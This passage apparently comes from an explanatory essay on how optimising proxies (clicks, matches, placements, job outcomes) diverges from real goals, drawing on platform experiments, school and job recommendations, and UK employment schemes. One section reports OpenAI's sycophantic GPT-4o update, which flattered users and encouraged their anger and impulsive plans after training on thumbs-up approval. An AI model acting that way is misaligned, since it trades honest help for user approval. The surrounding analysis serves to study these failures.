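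The gap is so large because the model limits engagement but not value. A user can engage only once per visit, so an item they adore adds little more to the count than one they mildly like. Each fan's enjoyment, (1 − p)/p, grows as fans become rarer, so the fans' combined value hardly changes. With one fan in 1,000 users, that fan receives about 35% of all the value under the mixed policy. If the fan valued the niche item at 10 instead of 999, the overall gain would be about 0.2%.

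The calculation also adds up value across people, so one person's delight can outweigh a small loss to hundreds of others. It assumes that tastes don't change and that the platform knows how many people like niche items and how much they enjoy them. Besbes and colleagues dropped this last assumption in simulations with a simpler policy, which shows a mixture of item types for a fixed number of visits and then settles on whichever type the user chose more often. The gap between engagement and value remained when people who liked niche items were rare enough.

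The 53% figure is therefore not an estimate for any real platform. More generally, a platform loses little by trying an unusual item on the same screen as a popular one. Recording watch time or payments might also capture some of the fan's enthusiasm, which a count of clicks misses.

In the model, users always choose what is best for them, so it leaves out the harm that worries many critics of social media. Real users may click on something that makes them angry and wish they hadn't.

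### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues tested for this in February 2023, without Twitter's cooperation. They recruited 806 users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

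The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

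Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest tweets, but they liked its political choices less. An average over all tweets would have hidden this difference. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak but useful guide to what users wanted in general, but it was misleading for politics.

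The researchers also built a third feed by picking, from the same 20 or so tweets per person, the ten that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Giving people what they ask for may therefore show them fewer opposing views. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this.

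The pool had only 20 tweets, and the algorithm had already chosen about half of them, so a feed built from everything on Twitter might look different. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit shows how people judged individual tweets on one day, but doesn't establish whether the algorithm changed their lives or opinions over time.

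### Experiments that changed the feed

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. Wellbeing depends on much more than a feed, so a small benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

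The algorithm also moved these users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards. A platform could cause such a change unintentionally, since engagement figures do not measure users' opinions.

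Other researchers have used browser extensions to rerank posts as a page loads. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this on X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the work in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, the extension pushed these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. In all, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, which included three days without changes.

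People who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than the control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Reducing the posts also lowered users' anger by about five points on a 100-point scale while they were scrolling, but a survey after the experiment did not show this effect.

None of the changes in engagement was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the new ranking would not hurt a platform's business. Users who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but a real drop of that size would worry any company that sells advertising.

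*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which had more power to detect small changes. It studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, for up to six months around the same election. A browser extension either applied one of five new rankings to a person's feed or left the feed unchanged. Two of the rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that both parties would value and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

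| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Change compared with the normal feed |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Reported experience of social media | −0.038 standard deviations |

The increase on X suggests that its normal ranking did not maximise even the time people spent there, at least on computers. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume that anything good for society is bad for business. The extension did not cover phones, so it could not show whether people's total use changed.

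The new rankings also made users' reported experience slightly worse, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. But the ranking that added news was also one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

### The platforms' case for engagement

Platforms have reasonable arguments for relying on engagement. People who use a feed could spend that time on something else, so their choices reveal something about what they value. In the Twitter audit, the algorithm's choices did slightly better than the newest tweets. Engagement data also cover every user and every post, while few users ever answer a survey. If 60 of 100 viewers say a video was worth their time, the true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and a new video may not get even 100 answers.

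Survey answers also contain errors. Rating 20 tweets in a row is tiring, and people who agree to do it may differ from those who don't. People also don't always know why they do things. In the Reddit experiment, a post's position strongly affected engagement, but participants rarely mentioned it as a reason for their choices. Someone may also ask for more serious news because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it.

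The way researchers ask users what they want also affects which feed they prefer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed to the baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. Those who used a more structured method preferred their feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%.

These are good reasons to keep engagement data, but not to treat engagement as the goal. With a million clicks, a platform can measure precisely what people click on, but not whether they would choose it on reflection. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to suit themselves. Their orderings differed from the engagement-maximising order more than random orderings did. For news, at least, collecting more clicks would not have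 brought a platform closer to what these users said they wanted.

### Too many matches for a few people

Dating sites and job boards recommend people to each other, so one user's recommendations affect other users' chances. Many of these platforms maximise the number of matches, their equivalent of placements. On a dating site, a match usually means that two people have liked each other's profiles. Ranking everyone by their chance of a match puts the same popular users at the top of many lists. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, point out that a popular user can get to know only so many people, however many matches the platform counts.

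*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of a large Japanese dating site were more likely to leave if they had few matches, and that the first few matches made the most difference. A site that maximises total matches can therefore keep fewer users than one that spreads matches more evenly. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's chance of staying another month is 40% with no matches, 60% with one, 70% with two, 75% with three and 77% with four. If one popular user gets four matches and two others get none, the site can expect to keep 0.77 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.57 of the three users. If each gets one match, it can expect to keep 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of them, with one match fewer in total.

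Kishimoto and colleagues designed a ranking method that estimates these effects. Let f(x, m) be the chance that user x stays after m matches, and let r be the chance that x and y match. The benefit of showing y to x is roughly

[f(x, m_x + r) − f(x, m_x)] + [f(y, m_y + r) − f(y, m_y)],

where m_x and m_y are the numbers of matches that x and y already have. The first bracket is the gain for the person who sees the recommendation, and the second is the gain for the person in it. Finding the best complete list this way would take too long, so the method gives each candidate a separate score and sorts by it.

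In simulations with 1,000 users on each side, maximising matches produced by far the most matches but kept about the same share of users as random recommendations. The new method kept more users, though it produced about 70% as many matches.

The researchers then ran simulations based on records from the dating site, where matches were much rarer. This time, maximising matches kept more users than random recommendations or a method that shared out exposure fairly, though the new method still did best. When most people have hardly any matches, a system that produces more of them helps many users, so the total number of matches is a better proxy. Nobody has yet reported testing the new method on a live site.

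Retention is also a proxy, and an odd one for a dating site, because many users join hoping to leave. Kishimoto and colleagues counted users as retained if they logged in the following month, so two people who fell in love and deleted the app would both count as failures. The researchers call retention the ultimate goal for many platforms because subscriptions depend on it, but that makes it the company's goal, not necessarily the users'. To measure users' success, a site would have to ask people why they left.

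Spreading recommendations more evenly is another possible solution. Tomita and Yokoyama maximise the product of users' expected matches instead of the sum. If one user can expect nine matches and another can expect one, the sum is 10 and the product is 9. If they can expect five and four, the sum falls to 9 but the product rises to 20, so their method prefers the second outcome. In their tests, almost no user would have been better off with someone else's share of the recommendations, and the number of matches remained competitive.

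Spreading applicants across jobs can also go too far, and a jobseeker may be shown unattractive jobs simply because the platform wants to save the good ones for others. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, proposes that each person's list should be the best one for that person, given the lists that everyone else receives. Jobs with many applicants move down the list because this applicant is unlikely to get them, and nobody gets a worse list just to make room for others. In tests with synthetic and dating data, the method also produced more expected matches than the alternatives.

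### Recommended schools that fill up

School places are scarcer than matches on a dating site, and families who follow bad advice may have to live with the result for years. New York City's eighth-graders choose from over 900 high school programmes. Each student submits a ranked list, and a central algorithm assigns the places. The city tells applicants whether their chance of an offer from each programme is high, medium or low, where "high" means at least 99%.

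Those chances assume that other applicants behave roughly as they did before. If the city recommended the same programme to everyone with a high chance of getting in, many would apply and some would miss out on the place they had expected. The same kind of crowding occurs at the busiest refugee offices. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated this crowding in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, using applications from 2024-25. The simulation covered pupils from middle schools that sent few children to high-performing high schools, and 56 programmes at such high schools.

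In one simulation, 20% of pupils added a recommended programme to the top of their list. The researchers compared recommending every suitable programme to every pupil with a method that limited how often it recommended each programme.

| Method | Recommendations | Accepted, among those who applied | Pupils matched to a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend everything suitable | 26,325 | 70% | 1,597 |
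| Limit and spread recommendations | 16,175 | 89% | 1,744 |

The limited method made 39% fewer recommendations but placed 9% more pupils. Crowding did the most harm to pupils with the fewest options. Without limits, 52% of applicants to recommended programmes got in if they had only one suitable programme nearby, compared with 91% if they had five or more. Limits raised these figures to 76% and 96%.

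To set the limits, the researchers simulated the previous year's admissions many times. They adjusted the number of recommendations for each programme until nearly all applicants with a high chance of admission would still get in. The method then gives as many pupils as possible one recommendation before it gives anyone a second.

The city tried the method with 15 programmes in autumn 2025. The parents of randomly selected pupils received emails listing nearby, high-performing programmes where their child was likely to get an offer. The final comparison covered 444 pupils in the email group and 822 in the control group. For each control pupil, the researchers worked out which programmes the method would have recommended.

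| Outcome | Emails | No emails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The emails clearly changed applications. Their effect on places is less certain, because the difference is only about ten pupils. No pupil who received emails was turned down by a recommended programme, but such programmes considered only 25 of them, because the others won a place they had ranked higher. This doesn't prove that the limits prevented crowding, because the trial compared limited recommendations with no recommendations, and 444 pupils were probably too few to cause much crowding even without limits.

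Measuring the emails' impact by clicks would have exaggerated it. About 20% of the families who received the emails clicked on a link, but the emails raised the share who applied by only about six percentage points and the share who got a place by about two.

A place in a recommended programme also doesn't necessarily make a pupil better off. High schools qualified partly through graduation rates of at least 95%, which may reflect the pupils they admit more than how well they teach. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria don't measure a school's impact. In a survey after applications closed, the most common reason for ignoring a recommendation was that the programme's subject didn't interest the child.

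If the scheme expanded, it would soon run short of places. The researchers estimate that at most 873 of the 4,982 eligible pupils from 2024-25 could have gone to the 15 programmes without taking places from others with a high chance. Only 42 did so that year. When the researchers recalculated the limits with the next year's applications, the safe number of recommendations fell to zero for four of the programmes.

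### Job recommendations and actual hires

Employment registers let researchers check whether job recommendations lead to work as well as clicks. In *How Can AI Improve Search and Matching?* (2023), the economists Thomas Le Barbanchon, Lena Hensvik and Roland Rathelot tested a system on Sweden's largest online job board. It learned from users' clicks and recommended vacancies that similar users had looked at. People who saw the recommendations were more likely to click on those jobs and apply for them. Their employment over the next six months was also 0.6% higher, which means about 503 people had work for every 500 who would have had it without the recommendations.

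In this case a system trained on clicks did help people into work, perhaps because applying for a job takes effort and people seldom do it on impulse. Recommending a particular vacancy raised a jobseeker's chance of working for that employer by 5%, a relative increase in a very small probability. The gain is small, but showing someone a list of vacancies costs very little. The researchers found little sign that the people who saw recommendations were taking jobs from others.

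The French public employment service tested a recommender system designed from the start to increase hiring. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (2024), by Luc Behaghel and colleagues, describes the experiment, which covered about 1.2 million jobseekers and 100,000 workplaces. Jobseekers were encouraged to apply to firms that seemed likely to recruit, and the recommendations were spread out to avoid sending everyone to the same firms. The encouragement raised the rate at which women found jobs by 2% in relative terms. Both women and men became more likely to be hired by the firms recommended to them.

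Crowding may still limit such schemes. Chiang and colleagues cite a large study of online job-search advice by Steffen Altmann and others, in which the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice. An experiment that gives recommendations to a few people can therefore overstate the benefit of giving them to everyone.

### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

Chatbots can learn from users' approval much as feeds learn from clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

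OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, whose weights affect how the models behave, much as the weights in a feed affect its order. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

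The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results from users. The company later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the thumbs signal from the other changes, so how much the signal contributed is uncertain. The approval seems to have been genuine. The model validated users' doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and someone who receives an answer like that may well press thumbs-up.

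## Ways to keep the measure and the goal together

OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because users could see the fault in their own conversations. A housing office may not get that warning, and its placement figures can look good for years while families keep moving out. Its managers can choose a better target, pursue the target less hard, or check the results independently of the target.

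### Waiting for a later result

The office could score placements by whether the family is still there after a year, so that stability counts. With the invented figures for North Street and South Street, this would nearly double the expected number of lasting homes. The Swiss refugee trial also used a later outcome as its target, and the benefit appeared only after the first year.

The drawback is slow feedback. An office that makes 40 placements a week will make about 2,080 before the first family has been placed for a year. If the new scoring rule is bad, it will have affected all of them. Conditions may also change during the wait, as they did in Switzerland when the pandemic arrived.

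A later measure is not always closer to the goal. In the American job-training experiment, results measured 13 weeks after participants left the programme were usually less closely related to its impact than results measured on the day they left.

How much an organisation gains by waiting depends on how effects develop over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Large platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months, but they care about results over quarters or years. The participants thought that effects seldom switch between good and bad after an experiment ends. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results.

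The exceptions tend to involve pricing, games that charge players aggressively, and the quality of content.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook switched off some quality checks, including those on clickbait, for a random group | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
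| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

Participants suspected that published accounts exaggerate such reversals because reversals make interesting stories. They also admitted that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because companies reserve long experiments for their most important changes. The cases involving quality deserve attention even if they are rare, because a count of clicks or placements is most likely to leave out quality.

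### Predicting the later result from early signs

Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index to shorten the wait. It combines several early measurements into a prediction of the later outcome.

1. Researchers take older records that contain the early measurements S, the later outcome Y and background facts X. From these they estimate the index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], which is the average later outcome for people with early results s and background x.
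2. They run a new experiment and record only the early measurements.
3. They estimate the long-term effect as the average of μ in the treated group minus the average of μ in the comparison group.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. Among people with the same background (X), who receives the treatment must be as good as random. The treatment must affect the late result (Y) only through the early measurements (S), so that once researchers know S and X, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help them predict Y. The link between early and late results must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

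Suppose the housing office measures only whether a family is still in its home after three months. In the records, 80% of the families who stayed three months went on to stay a full year. The office then tries a new service that pays families a bonus for staying three months, and funds the bonus by cancelling the support visits they used to get afterwards.

| | Usual service | New service |
|---|---|---|
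| Still there after three months | 70% | 80% |
| Predicted by the index to be there after a year | 56% | 64% |
| Actually there after a year | 56% | 52% |

The bonus keeps more families for three months, so the index rises by eight points. But without the visits, only 65% of those families complete the year, which is 52% of all families (0.80 × 0.65). The index is wrong because the cancelled visits affect the outcome but not the early measurement.

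*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) points out that adding early measurements makes it more plausible that together they carry the whole effect. For instance, the office might have noticed that families were phoning less often for help. But more measurements do not remove the error that arises when something missing from the records influences both the early and the late results, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) examines.

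Suppose that on a video platform, one extra hour of viewing a week raises a user's chance of staying by one percentage point, and a one-point fall in satisfaction lowers it by two. People with plenty of free time watch more and also stay longer, so in the records each extra hour is associated with a chance of staying that is three percentage points higher. A change that adds an hour of clickbait and lowers satisfaction by one point then appears to raise the chance of staying by 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point, when its true effect is 1 − 2 = −1. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

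Field tests of the index have been fairly encouraging. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers wanted to raise revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of data, they could not distinguish the index's estimates from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Rules that directly targeted revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. A rule built on the index performed about as well as one built on the true outcome, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

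The Netflix results are more mixed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared decisions based on a surrogate index with decisions based on two months of data. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed the two-month test. But only 65% of the changes that passed the two-month test had passed on the index, so Netflix would have needed about 53% more short experiments to achieve the same gains.

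Those figures are compatible with 95% agreement. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes pass the two-month test. The index detects 6.5 of them, misses 3.5 and gives about 1.7 false positives, so the two methods give the same result for about 95 changes, mostly ones that fail both. High agreement can therefore hide many missed improvements.

### How platforms learn from past experiments

Large platforms can also choose proxies by checking which early effects predicted late ones in past experiments that ran long enough to show both. Random assignment balances free time and other hidden traits across the groups in each experiment, a balance that ordinary records lack. Most of the workshop participants preferred this approach when a platform has enough long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on ordinary records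 often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

Chance can still make early and late effects look related when they aren't. If an experiment's treated group happens to contain more keen users, both effects will look positive even if the change did nothing. Across hundreds of experiments, such imbalances make the two effects seem to move together. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Both halves reflect the real effect of the change, but a chance imbalance in one doesn't carry over to the other.

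The supply of experiments is a harder constraint. To learn an index from experiments alone, a platform needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components. The long experiments available are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. A proxy that works for changes to notifications may also be misleading for changes to ranking.

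One participant described how a good proxy can fail once staff act on it. A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and respond by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it might no longer predict activity on day 60, since the original correlation came from people who returned because they wanted to.

Participants generally favoured simple proxies over elaborate ones. They said it was often hard to find a better proxy than the short-term version of the outcome itself. For example, this week's active users can serve as a proxy for active users in six months. Managers also lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it moved.

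All these methods predict an outcome that the company has chosen, usually continued use or revenue. A company could predict long-term use perfectly without knowing whether its users are better off, as with the dating sites that count a happy couple's departure as a failure.

### A floor under the placement count

An office that has good reasons to count placements can keep doing so and add a minimum standard. Return to the housing office with 120 staff hours a week, where quick placements take two hours and careful ones three. Suppose it maximises placements on the condition that at least 70% of them last. With q quick and c careful placements, the condition is

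0.5q + 0.8c ≥ 0.7(q + c),

which simplifies to c ≥ 2q. The office must make two careful placements for every quick one, and 120 hours allow 15 quick and 30 careful.

| Minimum share that last | Quick | Careful | Total placements | Placements that last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 60% | 34.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 30.9 |
| 70% | 15 | 30 | 45 | 31.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 32 |

With the 70% floor, the office recovers three-quarters of the lasting homes it lost by maximising volume, and still houses five more families a week than it would through careful work alone.

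The office could instead combine the two goals in one score, such as the number of placements plus w times the number that last. Quick work then scores 60 + 30w and careful work 40 + 32w, so careful work scores higher only if w is above 10. The office would do only quick work at a weight of 9 and only careful work at 11. No weight makes it prefer a mixture, because each hour it moves from one method to the other changes the score by the same amount. A floor is easier to set in this case, since managers can more sensibly discuss whether 70% is acceptable than whether w should be 9 or 11.

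Both methods need data on which placements last, so they have the same delays as a later target. Small numbers also make the rate vary by chance. An office whose true rate is exactly 70% will fall below the floor in about half of all weeks, so managers should judge it over a longer period.

The office can also meet a floor by choosing which families it helps. Suppose half the families have steady incomes, and quick placements last for 75% of those families but only 25% of the others. If the office took only families with steady incomes, it could make 60 quick placements a week without visiting any flats, and 45 of them would last. It would meet the 70% floor while the other families waited.

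### Paying for jobs that last

The UK tried to solve this problem by paying contractors mainly for keeping people in work. Its Work Programme, which took nearly two million referrals between 2011 and 2017, paid a contractor a fee once a participant had spent 13 or 26 weeks in employment, depending on the group, and smaller fees for each further four weeks up to a limit. Contractors could choose their own methods. The government set higher fees for groups it considered harder to help, so that contractors would not neglect them.

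Some evidence suggests that the programme worked. Kay and Marlow (2020), in *The Work Programme*, estimated its impact on people aged 25 or over who had claimed benefits for a year while looking for work. The government had launched the programme everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group until it closed. Kay and Marlow therefore compared people who reached the one-year mark just before the closure with people who reached it just after.

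The earlier group spent 17 more days in work over the next two years. Only 38% of them took part, so if the whole effect came from participants, each gained about 46 days. Changes in the labour market between the two periods could move this estimate by as much as 16 days, and it covers only the programme's last months. It also cannot show whether paying for lasting jobs helped, because there was no similar group whose contractors were paid differently.

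The higher fees did not prevent neglect. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) quotes an early official evaluation, which found that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime". Parking means giving little help to people who seem unlikely to earn the contractor a fee. A subcontractor described a traffic-light system in which staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week, while "red" ones might get a phone call once a month.

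Carter and Whitworth argue that the fees failed because the payment groups were too broad. The government defined these groups mostly by the type of benefit a person received. Using a national household survey, the researchers identified 528 people who resembled participants in the main groups, and predicted each person's chance of moving into sustained work within about a year. About 37% of the tenth with the best predicted chances did so, compared with less than 2% of the tenth with the worst. Almost all of this variation lay within the payment groups, so a contractor would earn the same fee for people with very different chances of finding work.

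If a contractor's fee were, hypothetically, £4,000, a person with a 37% chance of success would be worth £1,480 in expected fees, and one with a 2% chance would be worth £80. Spending £1,000 on intensive help to raise the second person's chance to 12% would add £400 in expected fees, leaving the contractor £600 worse off. The help would be profitable only if the fee were above £10,000.

The survey sample was small and included none of the programme's actual clients. The government also had evidence of progress. In *Work Programme*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, McVey (2015) reported that 1 in 10 new claimants of a sickness and disability benefit had worked for at least three months after a year on the programme, up from 1 in 25 in the earliest groups. A stronger economy may explain part of the rise, and the figures do not measure how much help these people received.

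Carter and Whitworth proposed basing fees on each person's predicted chance of work, in three broad bands, much as Australia did. This would narrow the differences within each group. But Australia's system also had problems with parking and gaming, and the Belgian study of job counselling found that the people with the worst chances of work are not necessarily those who would benefit most from help.

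### Restart and its service standards

Restart, which began in England and Wales in 2021, kept payment by results but added a fixed fee and rules about service. According to the National Audit Office's *The Restart scheme for long-term unemployed people* (2022), payments for results made up 70% of the original contract value. That share fell to an average of 56% when the number of clients was half what the government had expected. The Department for Work and Pensions later restored it to 70%.

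Under the Restart Scheme, a contractor earns the fee for a job outcome when a participant's earnings reach the equivalent of 16 hours a week at the National Living Wage for 26 weeks, or 416 hours of pay. Someone who works 40 hours a week at that wage reaches that threshold in under 11 weeks, so the measure of a "sustained" job partly rewards longer hours and higher pay instead of duration. It still filters out the briefest jobs. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Restart Scheme statistics to April 2025* (2025), 43% of participants who had completed 12 months of support had some earnings, but only 30% had reached a job outcome.

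Most of the fees still pay for jobs that people would have found anyway. The department expected 36% of participants to achieve a job outcome with Restart, and about 30% to do so without it. A contractor can therefore do well or badly for reasons that have little to do with its work, such as the local job market.

To discourage parking, the department set nine service standards, similar to the housing office's floor. For example, contractors had to hold a face-to-face review with nearly every participant at least every four weeks. By September 2022, average performance was below the required level on six of the eight standards with data, although it was improving. The department could withhold up to 40% of a contractor's monthly fixed fee, but had deducted only 0.8% of the fees it had paid and deferred another 1.9%. Several contractors complained that proving compliance took time away from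 helping people.

A standard for the number of meetings also cannot guarantee that they are useful. The Learning and Work Institute's *The Evaluation of the Restart Scheme* (2024) found that participants' experiences varied even where contractors complied. The scheme was less able to help people with physical or severe mental health conditions, those out of work for more than about two years, and the highly skilled. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Restart Scheme extension qualitative research* (2026), staff likewise considered the scheme less effective for people with health problems or limited English. Contractors' staff named insecure and seasonal work as the most common obstacle to lasting jobs.

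This evidence is weaker than the evidence of parking in the Work Programme, because a contractor may try hard to help someone with a serious illness and fail. The National Audit Office calculated that contractors still had a reason to concentrate on easier clients whenever better results would cost much more, but it could not tell whether they did so.

### Stopping short of the maximum

If the worst damage comes from pushing a proxy too far, a system could simply push less. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. Designers first decide how large the angle θ between the proxy and the true goal might be. Training then continues only while

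gain in proxy / change in policy ≥ sin θ · (size of the proxy reward).

Once gains become smaller than this, some goal within the angle θ would start to fall.

The rule can be applied to the earlier example of an office that can earn up to 10 points in total for speed and fit, starts with 5 for fit, and maximises speed. Each unit of change in policy adds one point of speed until the office reaches the 10-point limit. After that, it has to give up fit for speed, and each unit adds only 0.71 points of speed. An office that allows for an angle of 63 degrees stops at the limit, because 0.71 is less than the sine of that angle, 0.89. If it allows for only 27 degrees, the sine is 0.45 and it continues to the highest speed.

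| True goal | Actual angle | Angle allowed for | Goal where the office stops | Goal at the highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed plus twice the fit | 63° | 63° | 15 | 10 |
| Speed plus twice the fit | 63° | 27° | 10 | 10 |
| Twice the speed plus fit | 27° | 63° | 15 | 20 |

The rule is useless if designers trust the proxy too much, as in the second row, and it wastes a good proxy if they trust it too little, as in the third. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, where they knew the angle, the rule always prevented the goal from falling. But it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the simulated world. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. Designers could estimate the angle by occasionally evaluating the true goal, for instance by asking experts.

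Their experiments controlled the strength of optimisation by keeping policies partly random. A placement office can do something similar by choosing at random among its top-scoring options. In the earlier example of 10,000 homes, about ten scores contain enormous typing errors, which reduce the expected suitability of the top-scoring home to about zero. If the office instead picks at random from the top 100, about 90 of those homes will have scores without these errors, and the expected suitability is about 1.7. Without any errors, the top home's expected suitability would be 2.72, so picking at random gives a less suitable home on average when the scores are sound.

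Drawing lots helps much less when the score omits a goal. In the example where the fastest homes fit badly (r = −0.6), the fastest of 100 homes has an expected value of −0.5, and a home drawn at random from the fastest tenth has an expected value of about −0.35. Both are worse than a random choice from all 100 homes.

A lottery among near-equals also sends some families to homes that staff would not normally have chosen, and their outcomes begin to fill the gaps that selective labels leave in the records. An office can limit any harm to families by drawing lots only when the predicted difference is small.

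### Checks outside the target

Managers can use a standing comparison group to find out whether the service makes a difference, which they can't learn from any of these repairs. Every year, the housing office might place a random tenth of families by its old procedure and compare how they fare with how the other families do, without tying any bonus to the result. It would have to divide the homes between the two groups in advance, as the Swiss trial did with its places.

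The comparison would take years to detect small differences. If the office houses 2,000 families a year and about half stay for a year, one year's results would reliably show only a difference of about ten percentage points or more. Five years' results would show a difference of about five points or more, but the office would probably have changed its software by then, so the results would combine several versions. Sigerson and colleagues discuss the same difficulty on platforms, but still conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a proxy.

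Managers may object that a comparison group denies some families a better service. Those families do lose out if managers already know which procedure is better, but otherwise the comparison is how managers find out. Where a service has too few places for everyone, a lottery can be a fair way to allocate them.

The Work Programme included part of such a check. Two or three contractors worked in each area, and the government assigned clients to them at random, so analysts could compare contractors fairly with one another, but could not compare the programme with having no programme. Restart has only one main contractor per area. The department thought competition had hindered cooperation and had no evidence that it improved performance, but the change also removed the random comparison. The National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* advises governments to plan at the outset how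 they will evaluate both a scheme and the effect of paying by results.

Following people beyond the contract period can reveal effects that shorter tracking would miss. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Work Choice impact evaluation* tracked people for eight years after their referral to an employment programme for disabled people. Early participants spent 337 more days in employment than a comparison group, and their employment rate was still 10.9 percentage points higher at the end. People were not randomly assigned to the programme, so participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure. The full results came years after the programme took its last referrals in 2018, too late to improve it.

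Surveys are quicker and cover things that administrative records leave out. The government commissioned repeated surveys of about 6,000 Restart participants, who gave the scheme an average of 6.5 out of 10 in each of the first two rounds. Participants can judge whether an adviser understood them, but not whether they would have found work without the scheme.

Letting staff overrule a system is a way to use information that only they have. The government expected job-centre staff to refer 82% of the people whom its computer identified for the Restart scheme, but they referred 43%. In more than half of the cases they turned down, they judged the scheme unsuitable, for example because the person was homeless or needed other help first. In the rest, the person no longer qualified. The National Audit Office watched some of these decisions and found them sensible.

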